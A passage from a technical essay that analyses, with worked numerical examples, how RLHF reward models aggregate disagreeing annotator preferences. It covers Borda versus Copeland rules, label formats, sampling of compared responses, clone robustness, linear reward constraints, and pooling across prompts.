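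A short calculation, which goes beyond their analysis, shows what happens when developers collect many single labels. A randomly chosen annotator prefers y to z with probability P(y ≻ z), so the expected number of wins that y records is

sum over z ≠ y of P(y ≻ z)

This is the Borda sum, which is 1.4 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.4 for C. The expected loss also matches, because each pair's loss, averaged over random annotators, is the same expression that the Borda theorem starts from. Collecting one label per pair therefore gives a noisy sample of the Borda objective.

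The noise matters less as the dataset grows, because a reward model can share what it learns between similar prompts. Suppose a set of prompts is so alike that the network gives the corresponding responses the same rewards, and each prompt's three pairs have one label each from random annotators. B, the population's Condorcet winner, comes first 36% of the time with one prompt, about one time in seven with 30 prompts, and about 3% of the time with 100.

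If the network could instead fit every prompt separately, the single-label theorem would hold for each prompt, and the rewards would reproduce whichever labels the developers happened to draw. That gives no reason to expect the rewards to match well with what most people prefer, so it doesn't explain the success of RLHF.

Many prompts in public datasets have only two responses. If the pair has one label, the preferred response is trivially the Condorcet winner, and aggregation happens only across prompts, where the averaging argument applies.

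Xiao and colleagues call the single-label result "largely incidental" and a product of limited budgets. They recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several annotators per pair. Later work does not always distinguish the Condorcet winner in the collected labels from the one in the population. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) report that RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency when a single evaluator labels each comparison, but they do not specify that this refers to the winner in the collected labels. Their own model fits rewards to the average preference probability across annotators, which leads to Borda when the reward for each response can be set freely.

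### One annotator ranks every response

The OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues quote differs from the random draws above, because one annotator ranks all the sampled responses to a prompt. All the comparisons for that prompt then come from the same person. They cannot form a cycle, since a ranking has none. (Xiao and colleagues allow for cycles because they know of no requirement that annotators give a strict ranking.)

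For one prompt, the reward order is that annotator's ranking. In the running example, it is B, A, C with probability 60% and A, C, B with probability 40%. Social choice theorists call this method random dictatorship because one randomly chosen voter decides the outcome. Unlike the independent single labels, it puts B first more often than A.

The expected totals are the same as before, however. An annotator of the first type gives A one win and B two, and an annotator of the other type gives A two wins and B none, so the expected totals are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 for A and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for B. Correlation between one person's labels changes how much the totals vary but not their expected values.

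Pooling similar prompts therefore leads to Borda again, but more slowly. With 30 prompts, each ranked by a different random annotator, B comes first about 18% of the time, compared with 14% when the labels are independent.

### How large a majority vote has to be

Majority labels reach the Copeland order only if the vote reliably finds the population's majority. A small panel often does not. Let g be the probability that a panel's majority picks the response that 60% of the population prefers. When developers average over many panels, the general lemma ranks responses by their expected panel wins. These are

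- (1 − g) + 1 for A, which usually loses to B and always beats C
- 2g for B, which has a 60% majority against each opponent
- 1 − g for C

B overtakes A when g is greater than 2/3. The table assumes that each panel is a fresh draw from a large population with the same split of opinion as the five annotators.

| Label for each pair | g | A | B | C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 | A |
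| Majority of three | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 0.35 | A |
| Majority of five | 0.68 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 0.32 | B |
| Majority of the population | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | B |

A developer who takes a majority vote among three annotators may therefore still train a model that prefers A. As panels grow, the rule moves gradually from Borda toward Copeland, and closer contests require larger panels. When 60% of people prefer one response, the majority of a 25-person panel prefers it about 85% of the time. Xiao and colleagues name the need for many more annotators and much more data as the main limitation of their method. Comparing every pair among nine responses takes 36 judgments with one label per pair and 180 with five.

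If developers draw only one small panel for each pair and the network does not pool similar prompts, the outcome depends on who happens to be drawn, just as with single labels.

### When reward models compute Copeland winners

The remark by Swamy and colleagues that reward-based training is "akin to computing Copeland Winners" is true under fairly narrow conditions. Their formula adds up majority margins, and for n candidates a response's total margin is

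2 × (sum over z ≠ y of P(y ≻ z)) − (n − 1)

which is a rescaled Borda score. It matches wins minus losses when annotators are unanimous or evenly split on every pair, or when developers have replaced the votes with majority labels. The remark is also harmless when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, but it is false for split labels in general.

Their objection to reward models applies whatever the rule is called. In their example with options a, b, c and d, majorities prefer a to c, c to d, and d to a, and a and d share the highest total. An ideal logistic fit gives a and d equal rewards. In a real run, noise in the data puts one slightly ahead, and strong optimisation can then produce a policy that almost always picks it, a weakness Borda shares.

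Classifying a training objective by its loss alone can miss this dependence on labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists training objectives next to the voting rules they implement, and describes the Bradley–Terry loss as "Borda-like" when annotators differ or context is hidden. That description is accurate for datasets that keep the disagreement, but the same loss follows Copeland when applied to population majorities.

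### Which labels developers collect

Published accounts of labelling practice differ. Halpern and colleagues write that the developers of many prominent deployments deliberately reduce annotators' judgments to a majority vote and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. Xiao and colleagues write that each comparison usually has at most one annotator. A majority vote needs more than one annotator, so the two descriptions cannot apply to the same comparisons, but both can be true of different datasets or companies.

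The evidence is also dated. Halpern and colleagues cite works from 2020 to 2024 for majority voting, and Xiao and colleagues rely mainly on OpenAI's 2022 and 2023 descriptions of its procedures. Xiao and colleagues add that some studies, including the 2023 paper on the OpenAssistant dataset, assume that developers train on aggregated labels. None of this establishes which format the leading companies use in 2026.

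The format of the training data is also not enough to identify the voting rule, because a recorded comparison looks the same whether the preference came from one annotator or from a vote among twenty. Developers who keep split labels must either repeat the comparison once for each judgment or store the share of votes with it. Identifying the rule requires knowing how many people judged each pair and what developers did with the minority's judgments.

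AI judges complicate this further because their labels can be soft, meaning a probability such as 0.6, or hard, meaning only the name of the better response. Swamy and colleagues note that the preference function sometimes comes from a language model prompted to compare two outputs, and their method accepts any value from −1 to 1, so it allows both kinds of label.

Suppose a judge has the same preferences as in the running example's matrix. It gives A a 40% chance of being better than B, is certain that A is better than C, and gives B a 60% chance of being better than C. If developers train on the probabilities themselves, A comes first. If they round each probability to 0 or 1, B comes first. If they sample one answer from the judge for each pair, this is the single-label case, which matches Borda on average.

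Soft labels preserve disagreement among people only if the judge's probability matches the share of people who prefer a response. The probability might instead be the judge's confidence that B is the better answer, or that most people would choose B. A judge could reasonably be 90% confident that most people prefer B when only 60% do. If it gave B 90% against each of A and C, B's expected wins would be 1.8 and A's 1.1, so B would come first even though the labels are soft.

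## How the choice of compared responses changes the winner

A response's Borda score is an average over the responses it is compared with, so it depends on which responses those are. Annotators determine P, but developers determine the comparison distribution D and can change the winner by sampling different responses, even if they keep the full split of opinion in the labels.

### The one-fifth threshold

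The earlier fits to the running example compared every pair equally often, so A, B and C each made up one third of D. For other shares, with half a win for a response that meets itself, the scores are

Borda(A) = 0.5 · D(A) + 0.4 · D(B) + 1.0 · D(C)

Borda(B) = 0.6 · D(A) + 0.5 · D(B) + 0.6 · D(C)

Since the shares add up to 1, the difference simplifies to

Borda(A) − Borda(B) = 0.5 · D(C) − 0.1

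A comes first only if C makes up more than one fifth of the sampled responses. Below that share, B, the Condorcet winner, comes first. C is last in both cases, and the annotators' preferences are the same.

B does 10 percentage points better than A when the opponent is A or B, but 40 points worse when the opponent is C. One comparison with C therefore offsets four with A or B. More generally, if B's share against A is 1/2 + m, and A's share against C exceeds B's by g, A overtakes B when C makes up more than m/(m + g) of the opponents.

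The reference policy in the earlier examples produces A with probability 0.3, B with 0.6 and C with 0.1. If developers draw the compared responses from that policy, C falls below the threshold. The table shows the rewards, with B's fixed at 0, and how often the fully optimised policy then produces B.

| Compared responses | Reward of A | Reward of C | B at β = 1 | B at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
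| Every pair equally often | 0.31 | −1.24 | 58% | 9% |
| Drawn from the reference policy | −0.20 | −1.08 | 68% | 94% |

With a small KL weight, the choice of compared responses determines whether users nearly always see A or nearly always see B. Improving the reference policy can also change the winner. If a new version produces C 5% of the time instead of 25%, B replaces A as the top-ranked response. Adding deliberately poor responses to the dataset favours A.

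Majority labels protect a Condorcet winner from this effect, because that response has the highest score under any D that includes every response. Other results can still change. In the 23 ballots, for example, Y beats Z, so adding a second copy of Z breaks the three-way tie in Y's favour.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose the candidates are one copy of A, one copy of C and several copies of B, and developers compare every pair equally often. With three copies of B, C is one of five candidates, and A and B tie. With four copies, B wins with an average win rate of 0.54 to A's 0.52.

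Copying A also helps B. With four copies of A and one each of B and C, C is again one of six candidates, and B leads A by 0.60 to 0.58. Duplicates of A or B affect the contest between them only by reducing C's share of the candidates.

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the outcome, apart from which copy wins. Nicolaus Tideman introduced the condition in 1987, and Borda violates it. Halpern and colleagues argue that the problem is especially natural for language models, because a model can give the same answer with different wording, order of explanation or length. The number of variants in a dataset then depends more on how developers sampled and filtered the responses than on what people prefer.

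Generated responses rarely repeat word for word, and many appear in only one comparison. But a reward model gives similar responses similar scores, so the shares in D are best understood as the shares of different kinds of response.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend the voting condition to near-duplicates. They represent each response as a point in a space, where similar responses lie close together. A reward-learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

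- the new response and the existing one get rewards that differ by at most δ
- no existing response's reward changes by more than δ

The definition applies to data whose win rates match those of the population. When there is too little data for that, a near-duplicate can still add information about what annotators prefer. The definition is stricter than Tideman's because it constrains every reward, while his constrains only the winner.

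Under Bradley–Terry fitting, even adding an exact copy of a response can change the winner. In the counterexample, 40% of annotators tend to rank three responses in the order a, b, c, 30% in the order c, a, b, and 30% in the order b, c, a. When two responses are adjacent in an annotator's ranking, the annotator picks the higher one about 91% of the time. The table gives the win totals, counting half a win for a response against itself.

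| Response | One copy of c | Two copies of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c (each copy) | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Copying c moves first place from a to b, because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c only 45% of the time. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but Procaccia and colleagues note that preprocessing cannot make the ordinary fit robust to approximate copies.

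### Weighting responses by how distinct they are

Their solution is to give each response a weight w(y), the fraction of the response space that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. The weighted loss is

−sum over y and z of w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · sum over y of w(y) · r(y)²

A near-duplicate of a response takes over part of the region that belonged to the original, so together they have about the same influence as the original had alone. In one illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square, and one has a weight of 0.375. Adding another response a tenth of a side away from it gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42, which approaches 0.375 as the two move closer together.

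Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's rewards change gradually across the space. They also show that it ranks responses by

sum over z of w(z) · P(y ≻ z)

This is a Borda score with w in place of D. The weighted loss still depends on a distribution over opponents, but that distribution now comes from a measure of similarity rather than how often each kind of response appears in the data.

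The winner can depend on the measure. Suppose the response space is a line of length 1, with B at one end, C at the other and A at a distance x from B. The points closest to C cover a length of (1 − x)/2. A comes first if this length is more than one fifth, which requires x to be below 0.6, and B comes first if x is above 0.6. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that the method removes the need to find duplicates but requires specifying when two responses count as close.

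Each response's position usually comes from an embedding, which turns the text into a list of numbers. If the embedding places a correct calculation next to one with a wrong digit, the assumption that annotators value nearby responses similarly is hard to defend.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. Adding near-duplicates to the dataset changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the ordinary loss, but barely changed the average rewards under the weighted loss. The experiment shows that a neural network can have this weakness. However, the researchers constructed the duplicates themselves and say the experiment does not indicate how common duplicates are in practice.

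### What a change of sampler can achieve

A different approach is to choose D so that the preferred response wins. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study how far this can go. They analyse identity preference optimisation (IPO), which, like DPO, trains the policy directly on comparisons. With β as the KL weight, the fully optimised policy is

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(Borda(y)/β)

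where the Borda score is relative to D. A Bradley–Terry fit with free rewards gives the same order for the same D, so their results about order apply to reward models too.

No fixed D puts the Condorcet winner first for every preference matrix. Let s be C's share of the samples, however small. Suppose B beats A and C with probability 1/2 + s/4 each, and A beats C with probability 1 − s/4. B is then the Condorcet winner, but A has the higher Borda score. At s = 0.1, for example, B wins 52.5% of the time against each opponent, and A wins 97.5% of the time against C.

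For any matrix with a Condorcet winner, however, that response ranks first under some D. Developers can get such a D by making nearly all the samples the winner. The winner then scores about one half, and every other response scores less because it loses to the winner. This requires knowing the winner in advance, and it wastes comparisons. If 98% of the samples are B, about 96% of the pairs compare B with itself.

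Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preference matrix from earlier comparisons but leave the details to future work. They also argue that suitable distributions are plausible in practice because well-trained models tend to produce preferred responses more often.

A similar result holds when there is no Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group by majority. For some D, all members of the Smith set rank above all other responses. The proof draws opponents from the Smith set in proportions that let every member win at least half the time and every other response win less than half the time.

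A poorly chosen D can rank the Condorcet winner below most other responses. Suppose response 1 narrowly beats responses 2, 3 and 4, response 2 almost always beats 3 and 4, and response 3 almost always beats 4. If nearly all the samples from D are response 4, then responses 2 and 3 have Borda scores close to 1, while response 1, the Condorcet winner, scores just above one half and comes third. With more responses in the same pattern, the Condorcet winner can end up in any position except last. It can't come last because the average Borda score, weighted by D, is always one half, and a Condorcet winner always scores more than that.

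Sometimes no D recovers the whole majority ranking. Consider four responses with these shares:

| Response | over b | over c | over d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| b | – | 95% | 75% |
| c | – | – | 55% |

The majority ranking is a, b, c, d. The Borda order puts a above b only if a and b together are sampled more than four times as often as c and d together. It puts c above d only if c and d together are sampled more than four times as often as a and b together. These conditions can't both hold, so no sampling distribution D makes the Borda order match the majority ranking.

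The order is the same for every D if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when majorities prefer i to j and j to k, the share preferring i to k is at least as large as each of the other two shares. Any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model satisfy this condition. The running example does not, because a majority prefers B to A and 100% prefer A to C, but only 60% prefer B to C.

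How often the choice of D matters depends on the preferences. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) generated random datasets with three alternatives, a majority ranking and the same number of comparisons for each pair. They drew each majority share uniformly from between 50% and 100%. The Bradley–Terry fit differed from the majority ranking in 16.6% of the datasets. A direct calculation gives one in six, and in half of those cases the Condorcet winner loses first place. Developers who can choose any D can make the Condorcet winner lose first place in half of all the datasets. But these random datasets may not resemble the preferences of real annotators.

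Chen and colleagues built preference matrices from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of human ratings, by comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality. Their experiments used 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 with cycles. The preference shares in these matrices came from differences in rating scores, so the counts do not measure how often disagreement between annotators produces either pattern.

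Even when D can't change the order, it can change how strongly IPO separates good responses. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and −5. The two better responses each beat the worst more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with it barely distinguish them. If the worst makes up 90% of the samples and the others 5% each, IPO with β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the best response's probability to the second's by about 1.3. If the worst makes up 10% and the others 45% each, the factor is about 8. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to unlimited data would have the same reward difference in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, sampling more from the top of the ranking widens such gaps, and the effect can build up when a model repeatedly trains on its own samples.

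### Unequal numbers of comparisons

When both responses in a pair are independent draws, the pair (y, z) has weight D(y) · D(z). If developers choose the number of comparisons n(y, z) for each pair in some other way, the condition at the best fit is

sum over z of n(y, z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of n(y, z) · P(y ≻ z)

Predicted and actual wins still match for each response. But a response may have a high win rate only because it faced weak opponents, and the fit accounts for their strength, so the rewards no longer have to follow any common Borda score.

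In one dataset from the paper by Noothigattu and colleagues, response a beats c in 6 of 10 comparisons, c beats b in 100 of 101, and a and b are never compared. Overall, c wins about 94% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, yet the fit ranks a above c. It can match the observed win rates in both compared pairs exactly, with a's reward about 0.41 above c's and c's about 4.6 above b's.

They use this dataset to show that pooling can reverse a ranking on which two datasets agree. In their second dataset, a again beats c in 6 of 10 comparisons, but b now beats a in 100 of 101 and is never compared with c. The fit again ranks a above c, but the fit to the combined data ranks c first, b second and a last. This reversal cannot happen to a Bradley–Terry fit with free rewards if every pair within each dataset is compared the same number of times, because the fit then ranks responses by total wins, and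 these totals add when the datasets are combined.

In the running example, comparing the slopes of the loss when A and B have equal rewards gives a simple condition. A comes first only if

n(A, B) < 4 · n(A, C) · n(B, C) / (n(A, C) + n(B, C))

With 100 comparisons of each pair, the right side is 200 and A comes first. Reducing the comparisons between B and C to 20 lowers the right side to about 67. B then comes first, even though A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins only 60%.

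Counts can also depart from the product form when developers pair responses from different models. Suppose a new model produces only A and B, an old one produces only C, and every pair contains one response from each model. The data then contain no direct comparisons between A and B, and A comes first because it does better against C than B does.

### How developers choose the responses they compare

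In OpenAI's 2022 procedure, annotators ranked several responses to the same prompt. If the responses are independent samples from one model, every pair in the ranking is two independent draws, so the Borda result applies with D equal to that model's output distribution.

Procaccia and colleagues describe a different arrangement at Anthropic, also from 2022, in which crowdworkers could talk to a model about any topic. They say a model typically generates each pair of responses just before an annotator judges it. They also warn that some of the answers used to train ChatGPT may be more alike than others, depending on how OpenAI trained the model that wrote them.

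Chen and colleagues report that developers now often add comparisons of responses from the current model, and that some researchers select more informative candidates before comparing them. Such selection could change the winner. In the running example, filtering out most copies of C before annotators see them would make B win instead of A.

These accounts describe where the responses come from, but they don't give the share of poor responses, the share of near-duplicates, or the number of comparisons for each kind of pair. Without those figures, we can't predict from the preference matrix which response a Bradley–Terry reward model will rank first.

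## Reward models that cannot score each response freely

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response to every prompt, so training usually can't raise one response's reward without changing others. In the usual design, as Dong and colleagues describe it, a pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, whose numbers are called features, and a small final layer turns the features into the reward.

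The simplest case has fixed features and one weight vector θ:

r(y) = θ · x(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y)

where x(y) lists the d features of response y. The proof of the theorem set the slope of the loss to zero for each response separately. Here only the d weights can vary, so the best fit satisfies one condition per feature:

sum over y of x_k(y) · (predicted wins of y − actual wins of y) = 0 for each feature k

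The errors in the win totals no longer have to be zero. They only have to cancel when weighted by each feature.

With enough features, the errors vanish and the Borda order returns. The conditions force every error to zero if there are at most d + 1 responses and their features are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) proves that a linear reward can then produce any ranking. Four responses to a single prompt are therefore no problem for a model with hundreds of features. The constraint binds when thousands of responses to many prompts share the same weights.

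### The running example on a line

Suppose the only feature is length, which is 0 for B, 0.8 for C and 1 for A. Developers compare every pair equally often and record what share of people prefer each response in the pair.

| Response | Length | Actual wins | Predicted wins | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.4 | 0.94 | −0.19 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.09 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.97 | −0.15 |

The fit ranks the responses B, C, A. This puts the Borda winner, A, last, below a response that all five annotators like less. A reward that is linear in length alone can only rank responses from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest. B beats both of the long responses, A and C, by three votes to two. Those two wins outweigh A's unanimous win over C because A and C differ little in length.

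The order depends on where the responses lie. If C's length were below 2/3, the order would be A, C, B. If B lay between A and C, the order would be A, B, C, which is the Borda order. If A lay between B and C, the order would be B, A, C.

### Unanimity and majority rankings

Unanimity is another name for Pareto optimality. Borda satisfies it when every annotator has a complete ranking and the reward model can score each response freely. The fit on the line violates it by ranking C above A, even though everyone prefers A to C. The ranking A, C, B was available and would have matched that preference.

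*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from that annotator's own weight vector. This rules out blaming the features, as one could with length, which cannot express the majority's ranking B, A, C. The resulting problem, which the paper calls linear social choice, is to combine rankings that are linear in the features into one that is also linear. A ranking is feasible if some weight vector produces it without ties. Pairwise majority consistency requires a rule to return the majority ranking whenever one exists and is feasible.

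Even under this assumption, fitting can violate both conditions. The theorem covers every convex loss that never falls as a misordering grows, provided that the loss is lower for some correctly ordered lead than for a tie. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses qualify. For each of them, the fit violates the conditions on some set of responses and annotators.

The proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. In the following numerical version, length and accuracy are measured relative to response c. Three annotators give length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 4. The other two care only about brevity, so they give length a weight of −1 and accuracy a weight of 0.

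| Response | Length | Accuracy | Score from the three | Score from the two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All five annotators prefer c′, which is shorter and more accurate than c. The Bradley–Terry fit has weights of about 0.22 on length and 0.09 on accuracy, so it scores c higher. It also fails to reproduce the majority ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, which is feasible because three annotators hold it.

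If the copies were exact, the best fit would put a weight of 0.27 on length and none on accuracy. That combination best matches the 60–40 splits between the a, b and c groups. Moving the copies slightly apart adds a comparison between c′ and c, but two nearly identical responses get nearly identical rewards under any moderate weights, so this comparison's loss is close to log 2 whichever one comes out ahead. The fit has little to gain from getting it right. (The published proof gives the majority equal weights on the two features, which would make them prefer c to c′. Nasipuri and colleagues point out the mistake and say that it can be corrected, as the weights of 1 and 4 do here.)

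Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, isolate the cause with a single annotator. Suppose the annotator gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1, and three responses lie at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator ranks the third response above the second. If the model's weight vector must have length 1, the best fit is about (1.00, 0.06), which ranks the second above the third. This happens because comparisons with the distant first response dominate the loss, and they depend mostly on the first feature. With several annotators, it can happen without an explicit limit on the weights, because large weights increase the loss on pairs where annotators disagree.

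### Choosing among feasible rankings

Majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that in linear social choice, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee that its output respects unanimous preferences. The proof constructs majority preferences that form a ranking no linear reward function can produce, so any output must reverse at least one of them. For each possible output, some electorate has these same majority preferences but agrees unanimously on a pair that the output reverses.

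The paper's alternative is leximax Copeland. Among the responses that some weight vector can rank first, it gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills second place in the same way and continues down the ranking. A variant considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. If each annotator's ranking is feasible, this variant satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if more than half of the annotators do, and the winner stays first if an annotator moves it higher on their ballot.

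The guarantee depends on the assumption that every annotator's ranking is feasible. On the line, the only feasible rankings are A, C, B and B, C, A. Plain leximax Copeland returns B, C, A, which places C above A. Requiring the result to respect unanimous preferences leaves only A, C, B, which places B last even though three of the five annotators rank it first. The guarantee does not cover this case because those three annotators' ranking is not feasible.

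Leximax Copeland may have to solve on the order of m² linear programs to rank m responses. It also violates separability, which requires that if two groups of annotators separately produce the same ranking, the combined group produces it too. A linear version of Kemeny's rule satisfies separability but not unanimity, and imposing unanimity on it makes it violate separability. Leximax Copeland also determines only the ranking of the responses it was given. Many weight vectors can produce that ranking, and they may rank new responses differently.

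### Paying for the axioms with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that annotators are linear. They add an adjustment to each response's reward, which they call slack:

r(y) = θ · x(y) + ε(y)

A linear program finds the reward adjustments ε(y) with the smallest total |ε(y)| that give the response preferred unanimously or by a majority in each pair a higher reward than the other, by at least a margin η. When majority preferences form cycles, the method first drops enough of the non-unanimous ones to break the cycles. The adjusted rewards satisfy unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency on any data.

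For the three responses on the line, the smallest total slack is 1.2η, all of which lowers C's score. The adjusted ranking is B, A, C, which matches the majorities. But slack exists only for responses in the dataset, so developers can use only the linear part on new text, and that part still ranks the three responses B, C, A. A small total does not show that preferences are nearly linear, because developers choose η and because slack alone, with θ = 0, can produce any ranking of m responses with a total of about ηm²/4.

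A second program therefore also penalises the linear part for each required lead it does not reach. This penalty is a hinge loss on majority labels, so the method is closer to ordinary training than its derivation suggests.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the programs on 500 questions from the Habermas Machine dataset, in which five people rank four statements written by a language model. A linear Bradley–Terry fit to 768 fixed features reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. The second program reversed 0.4% of the unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the others.

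The 2.2% figure is more informative about the Borda theorem than the 22.7%. A fully optimised fit with free rewards would reverse no unanimous preference here, so the 2.2% comes from shared weights or incomplete optimisation. Borda itself can overrule a majority, so some of the 22.7% may come from the rule rather than from shared weights. The comparison also favours the new method, because it counts the same relations that the program tries to satisfy. It uses the data the methods were fitted to, so it does not show which one ranks unseen responses better.

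### Changing the data instead

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and study which comparisons would make the best fit satisfy unanimity. In a linear model, a comparison affects the fit only through the difference between the two feature vectors. They prove that if these differences have uniformly spread directions and equal lengths, the best fit satisfies unanimity, provided that at least two annotators have different weight directions and the loss meets mild conditions. The guarantee covers every pair, including those absent from the data.

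Under such even coverage, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and that annotator's weights. If θ ranked a pair against every annotator's preference, rotating it toward the unanimously preferred direction would reduce its angle to every annotator's weights, and the loss would fall.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails under the same ideal data. Suppose 60% of annotators share one weight vector and 40% share another. The axiom demands the first group's direction exactly, and it would demand the second group's as soon as their shares crossed 50%. The fitted direction lies between the two. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here, since many applications may call for a compromise. (Dong and colleagues describe this work as enforcing both axioms, but it proves the opposite for pairwise majority consistency.)

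When the features are fixed, it is easy to give the differences equal lengths by rescaling each one. Uniform directions are harder to arrange and may require reweighting or new comparisons. Even with uniform directions, unanimity can fail if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others, but it is still guaranteed if the lengths are bounded and vary in the same way for every direction and every annotator. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind constitutional AI, with each written principle as a voter. A handful of principles will often agree about a pair, whereas a large pool of annotators rarely will.

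### Richer reward functions

A more flexible score head does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity and pairwise majority consistency can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. In their construction, two thirds of the annotators care only about one feature, x₁, and the rest care only about another, x₂, so nobody objects to more of either. Yet the fitted reward is close to −x₁ − x₂, which penalises both. The responses the majority prefers have more x₁ but much less x₂, and the decrease in x₂ happens to match the best-fitting rewards exactly.

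Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result about unanimity for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. In both cases, the model class is fixed first, and the dataset is then chosen to make it fail. For any one finite dataset with distinct features, a sufficiently large network could still give every response its own reward. The construction needs 4 responses for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 14 for a cubic. They conjecture that the failure extends to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

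Dong and colleagues compare a reward model with a predictor that knows every entry of P, and divide the model's excess loss into two parts. Embedding loss is the information lost when the embedding maps different responses to the same point. Agreement cost measures how far the preferences between the responses it still distinguishes are from fitting any reward function. A finer embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it separates responses whose preferences form cycles.

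Merging responses can also change which one ranks first. If the score head is otherwise unrestricted, the Borda theorem applies to groups of merged responses. In the running example, if the embedding merges A and C, B ranks first because it wins 60% of comparisons against them. If the embedding merges B and C instead, A ranks first, with an average win rate of 70% against them.

Dong and colleagues illustrate their tradeoff with a cycle of three responses, in which each is preferred to the next in two thirds of comparisons. An embedding that merges two of the responses has only embedding loss, and one that separates all three has only agreement cost. The total is the same in both cases because the best fit gives all three responses equal rewards. More generally, if a finer embedding preserves all the distinctions of a coarser one and the score head is unrestricted, the finer embedding allows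 every reward function that the coarser one did. The lowest possible total loss on the same data therefore cannot rise.

In their experiments, on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, total error was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. This cannot happen under exact optimisation with nested embeddings, so it must have another cause, such as incomplete optimisation or embeddings that were not nested. The tradeoff describes how the composition of the error changes and is not a reason to expect coarse embeddings to fit better.

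### Pooling across prompts

Sharing parameters across prompts can make a reward model combine conflicting rankings, as an election does, even when annotators agree on every prompt. Suppose A, B and C now stand for styles of response, and all five annotators rank them A, C, B on 40% of prompts and B, A, C on the other 60%. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt is trained on the same matrix as in the running example. It ranks A first on every prompt, although all five annotators prefer B on 60% of them.

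*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) develops this into a comparison with elections over many districts. The voters are prompts, and the candidates are strategies that the model learned before preference training. Prompts that the model represents in the same way form a district and must share one strategy. Training affects both the district boundaries and each district's winner.

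In their example, the model cannot distinguish three prompts, so there is one district. The table shows one set of utilities for strategies U, V and W that fits this example.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| W | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Borda picks U, but W has the highest total utility. W is not the best strategy for any prompt, and comparisons do not record how narrowly it loses on the first two. Replacing Borda with Copeland would not help, because U beats both V and W on two prompts out of three. If W's utilities were 0.1 on every prompt, the rankings would not change but U would be the right choice, so no method that uses only these rankings can choose correctly in both cases. A model that could recognise prompt 3 would use V there and U elsewhere, for a total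 of 3.

Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, in which a model revisits its earlier steps, resembles W: it is often unnecessary but helps across many problems. For 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of pairs. Because both answers in each pair were correct, the test left out problems where backtracking makes the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The result supports the claim that backtracking loses when it isn't needed, but the test does not measure how backtracking would fare across a whole training set.

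### What carries over to large networks

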